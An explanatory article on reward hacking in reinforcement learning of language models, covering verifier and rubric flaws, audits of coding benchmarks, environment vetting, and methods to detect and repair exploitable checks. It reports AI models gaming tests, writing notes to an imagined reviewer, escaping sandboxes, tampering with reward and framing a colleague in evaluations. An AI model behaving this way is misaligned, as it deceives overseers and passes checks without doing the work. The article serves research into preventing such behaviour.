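When the agent in training is a language model, its reward usually comes from a check on its finished work, such as a program or an answer to a medical question. Developers call the task, its files and its check together an environment. Each check acts as a small reward function, so someone has to test whether it rewards the work people wanted.

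### Tests, answer checkers and rubrics

For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution. For code, the checker runs the model's program on the inputs in a set of unit tests and compares the results with the expected ones. Researchers call such an automatic check a verifier, and they call training with one reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward formula can be short. In *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a model earned 0.5 points if its program compiled and 3 more if the program passed the tests.

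Stories, advice and explanations have no such test. Developers often grade them with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a second language model judge how well each answer meets it. A language model may write the rubric too. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the model first identifies what the user wants and how an answer could fail while appearing relevant. It then writes hard rules, which every acceptable answer must meet, and principles, which an answer can meet to some degree. For a summary of at most 200 words, the word limit would be a hard rule and clarity a principle. The model should keep a criterion only if very different good answers could meet it, so that the rubric describes the task and not one way of doing it.

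### How verifier errors steer training

A verifier can accept wrong work if its tests leave out the inputs on which a program fails, or reject correct work if its tests require a detail that the task never mentioned. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

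The effect on training depends on how the algorithm uses the verdicts. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same task, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight programs, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

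| What happens in the group | Advantage of correct programs | Advantage of wrong programs that pass | Advantage of wrong programs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct programs pass, six wrong ones fail | +0.75 | – | −0.25 |
| Two correct and two wrong programs pass | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| No program is correct, one wrong one passes | – | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Two correct programs fail, one wrong one passes | −0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |

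In the second row, training encourages the wrong programs exactly as much as the correct ones. It encourages a wrong program most when that program is the only one that passes. Many systems also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which widens the gap between passing alone and passing with others. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this version. With eight answers, a wrong program has an advantage of 2.47 if it passes alone and 0.94 if it is one of four that pass.

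Hard tasks are therefore the most dangerous, because models produce few correct answers to compete with a wrong one that passes. Models also seem more inclined to take shortcuts on them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and automatically recorded when a model used one. For most of the five models in this experiment, hacking increased with difficulty. Telling the models not to hack made it less common but did not stop it. In a broader comparison of 12 models, with three games per run, the average share of runs with at least one hack ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. The researchers didn't train the models on these games, so the figures describe habits a model might bring to training.

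### What the training record cannot reveal

A rising reward doesn't show that a model is getting better at the task. Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p × (1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 70% while q rises from 20% to 50%, the average reward goes up but correct answers fall from 40% to 35%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, state the general condition. Correctness falls whenever

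p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

They also identify two effects that determine whether q grows. First, wrong answers that pass the check influence training in proportion to their share of all passing answers, so hacking can lead to more hacking. The second effect depends on what the kinds of answer have in common. Changes that make correct answers more likely than failing ones may also favour wrong passes over correct answers, which increases hacking further. If these changes favour correct answers over wrong passes instead, they can outweigh the first effect.

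Moya and colleagues then prove that no one can tell from the training record alone whether any passing answers are wrong. The record includes every task, answer and verdict, and the model's parameters. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers pass. The verdicts, and therefore the training, would be the same whether all 700 were correct or half of them were wrong. For the same reason, no method using only this record can guarantee fewer wrong passes without also losing correct answers.

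Reading the answers is still useful despite the proof, because the proof covers every definition of correctness that fits the verdicts, and a reviewer who knows what the task requires can rule most of them out. That knowledge has to come from outside the verifier, for example from an audit that establishes whether some of the passing answers are correct. In the researchers' experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced wrong passes and increased correct answers. The theory assumes that correct work never fails, but OpenAI's audit found that some popular tests reject correct answers.

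### Auditing coding environments before training

Rajan's audit, first published in June 2026 and revised in November, measured how often wrong programs pass their tests. A language model tried to write program changes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran these changes on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The first version of the audit found that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) were hackable. Rajan later compared the attacker's programs with the official solutions and found that on three of these tasks, the only passing "exploits" were the correct solution. For the remaining tasks, a second model wrote scripts that ran both programs on 6 to 12 inputs to see whether they behaved differently. Eleven tasks (22.4%) were still hackable. A stronger attacker raised the rate considerably:

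| Attacker | Tasks where a program that behaved differently passed | Tasks where it differed on a case in the task description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the solution | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the solution | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the solution | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A program that behaves differently from the official solution may still be a valid alternative, so the last column is the safer measure. The last row is closest to training conditions, since a model in training doesn't see the solution. The sample is small and comes from only two software projects.

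Rajan also examined solutions that had passed their tests and become training data for coding agents. In one public collection of 873 solutions, 19.4% gave a different result from the official solution on a case in the task description, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. The share judged wrong was 5.4% in a second collection and 2.3% in a third. No person checked these judgements. A second model reviewed the first collection without seeing the original verdicts and judged more of the solutions wrong. In total, 10.5% were judged wrong by at least one of the two models.

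These shares are much lower than the shares of hackable tasks, probably because the agents, unlike the attackers, were mostly trying to solve the problems. Reinforcement learning could narrow the difference because it makes any passing submission more common.

The audit found several kinds of flaw:

- **Too few inputs:** A program that only stores the answers to the tested inputs can pass.
- **Missing requirements:** The tests ignore part of the task, such as a security check that the program should keep.
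- **Wrong target:** The tests check unrelated work, so a program that ignores the problem can pass.
- **Loose grading:** The grader accepts results far outside the stated precision or doesn't examine part of the output.

Repairing the tests was harder than finding the flaws. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of them wrongly rejected the official solution. In the first round of repairs, a model judged seven of eight hackable tasks fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one fix. Rajan therefore recommends accepting a new test only if the official solution passes it and the exploit fails it. With this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in the first collection.

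Human repairs can also leave tasks hackable. The maintainers of another set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that 23 were still hackable.

### How Anthropic vets its environments

Fortune (2026) reported in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had named their training environments as a source of problems after their models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes vetting in more detail. The company had built an automated system to review all environments before and during training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than the system could vet them, partly because a person had to judge every flag it raised.

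In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and restored them only after repairing them.

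The new process still missed some flaws, and some faulty environments stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic wrote in September that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. The 10% figure isn't comparable with Rajan's rates, because it includes several kinds of fault and Anthropic did not publish the environments or its criteria.

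### Predicting when hacking will take over

An audit can identify a loophole without showing how soon a model will exploit it. Deng and colleagues tried to predict this before training. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks, and studied it in 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes.

The initial rate of hacking did not reliably predict when the onset came, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. The timing also depended on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of answers per task. Larger groups of answers brought the onset forward. If a model has a 1% chance of discovering a hack in each answer, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one hack about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time.

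Instead of training a language model, the simulator SimHack stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer for each task. At every simulated step, it draws answers at random and adjusts the probabilities, using patterns learned from a few real training runs. An answer to one task can also change the probabilities for other tasks, because a model that learns a shortcut on one problem may use it on others.

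The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in a larger model under eight training plans. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each plan had an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies so much by chance. The researchers then used SimHack to choose four task orders. In real training, hacking became dominant an average of 96.6% later with these orders than with four standard ones. Starting with easy tasks, a common choice, led to an earlier onset than many alternatives.

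SimHack delays hacking but doesn't close the loophole. It also needs real runs in which a detector has already labelled the hacks, so it can't reveal a loophole that nobody has noticed. Both models were small (0.6 and 4 billion parameters).

### Where to spend a limited number of stronger checks

A developer may have a better verifier, such as a much larger set of tests, but be unable to run it on every answer. Li and colleagues studied which passing answers to check. Their rule starts with the groups in which the fewest answers passed, because a wrong answer that passes there has the largest advantage. A rare correct answer in such a group keeps its reward, since the check changes only the rewards of wrong answers.

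The reward for a detected hack matters too. Consider the group of eight in which only one wrong program passes. If the developer lowers its reward from 1 to 0, all eight rewards are equal and every advantage is 0. Training then stops encouraging the hack but doesn't discourage it. Li and colleagues instead use

new reward = 2 × reward for failing − reward for passing

which is −1 here. The group's average becomes −0.125, so the hack's advantage changes from +0.875 to −0.875.

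They tested the method on programming problems, starting from a model whose answers were hacks about a quarter of the time. They had the budget to check a third of the passing answers.

| Which answers received the stronger check | Hacks in the last ten of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| Groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Single answers at random | 46% to 56% |

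The rule also used about half as many checks as the random methods, because the budget shrank as fewer hacks passed. All three methods used the same penalty, so the difference came from which answers each one checked. The ranges cover three runs of each method. On a second task, checking groups in random order also failed, though in a single run.

The method depends on a stronger, reliable check, but real software projects usually come only with their own tests, as Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*.

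### Repairing environments during training

Lu and colleagues, who work at Tencent, repair the faulty check while training continues. A detector looks for signs that an answer has exploited an environment, such as interference with the tests or different results when the program runs in a clean copy. The answer keeps its reward for that step. A separate language model then proposes a repair, which takes effect only if it passes three conditions:

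1. The task description and the existing scored tests stay intact.
2. The suspicious answer no longer passes.
3. A known correct solution, and earlier answers that raised no suspicion, still pass.

The second and third conditions also protect against false alarms. If the suspicious answer was correct, a repair that makes it fail should make the other correct solutions fail too, so the system rejects the repair. This holds if the tests treat all correct solutions alike.

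The researchers compared repair with other ways of responding to the same detector. They first taught a small model to hack with examples of hacking, then trained it on 256 tasks and tested it on 120 others.

| Response to a suspicious answer | Hacks during training | Test tasks solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give the answer no reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
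| Leave the answer out of training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment and similar ones | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Removing tasks worked worst. By step 55, only five of the 256 tasks were left. The hardest tasks tended to be removed first because shortcuts appear earliest where correct answers are rare. The last three responses all nearly eliminated hacking, so the advantage of repair is mainly that the model learned to solve more tasks. That advantage is less certain because the margins of error overlap with 120 test tasks, although direct comparisons favoured repair (p = 0.015 against giving no reward and p = 0.043 against leaving the answer out).

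The researchers had planted most of these flaws themselves, in eight families of similar tasks, so a repair for one task could easily carry over to others. Repairs may carry over less easily in a more varied collection of tasks.

### Testing rubrics

A rubric can fail in the same way as a set of tests. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a small model to write stories. Its reward rose steadily to near the maximum, but the share of comparisons it won against the untrained model did not consistently improve. They then had a judge compare stories in pairs and added one criterion every 100 steps, giving the newest criterion half the weight. This model was still improving after 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time.

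*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics before any training. It uses 169 questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer, so an honest answer has to explain what is missing. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. But a rubric written by a language model gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the absence of trials proved that the drug never works. An answer that stated 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

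The researchers repeated this test with rubrics from 11 language models. For each rubric, an attacking model tried to write the highest-scoring answer. The rubric failed if this answer made claims that the evidence did not support and still scored at least as high as the honest answer. Between 8% and 26% of rubrics failed on a set of 150 questions, and between 36% and 98% failed on 45 especially difficult ones. Rubrics based on a written list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed on the difficult questions, so rubrics can work for these questions if their author knows which claims the evidence supports.

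Asking the models to reward faithful use of evidence helped only partly. On the difficult questions, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for one model, from 42% to 36% for another and from 67% to 49% for a third. Only the third drop was clearly larger than chance would explain, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons.

The test uses a language model to decide whether an answer goes beyond the evidence, and that model can be wrong. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only this model. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The main results used Claude Opus 5, so their failure rates may be too low, but nobody has established which model judged most accurately. The questions are also designed to elicit overconfident answers, so the results don't show how often ordinary rubrics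 fail.

*Rubricon* (2026) uses a similar attack to improve a rubric. A model writes a deliberately weak answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists the answer's faults, and another model turns the valid ones into new criteria. In the ivermectin example, a reviewer would object that missing evidence doesn't show that the probability is zero, and the new criterion would penalise that inference.

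### When hacking spreads beyond the task

A faulty test may also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They described ways to cheat on coding tests in either a model's instructions or extra training documents, then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own collection where the cheating worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment.

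In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models. Most of the models learned to hack, but the effect on other behaviour was uneven. After training with the extra documents, the four models that learned to hack misbehaved in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases on average. Most of the increase came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague. One model did so 65% of the time but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of cases on any other test.

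Hacking wasn't the only possible cause of the misbehaviour. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's study. The comparison model for one of the most misaligned models also gradually misbehaved more, even though it could not hack. The replication therefore supports the claim that hacking can lead to other misbehaviour, but not that it reliably does.

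In a later, more severe test, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that the company knew were hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to get a high score. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The model had misbehaved less before this training, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. But all 80 environments were faulty, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few faulty ones would do in a normal training run. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

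The 2025 study's best-known remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Cheating then no longer breaks the model's instructions, so learning to cheat should be less likely to encourage other misconduct. *Steering RL Training* tested whether inoculation prompting also keeps models from learning to cheat, which is not its aim, and found modest protection that varied greatly between runs and somewhat reduced performance. Developers who use it still need to find and repair the faulty tests, because a model that passes them by cheating hasn't learned to do the task.
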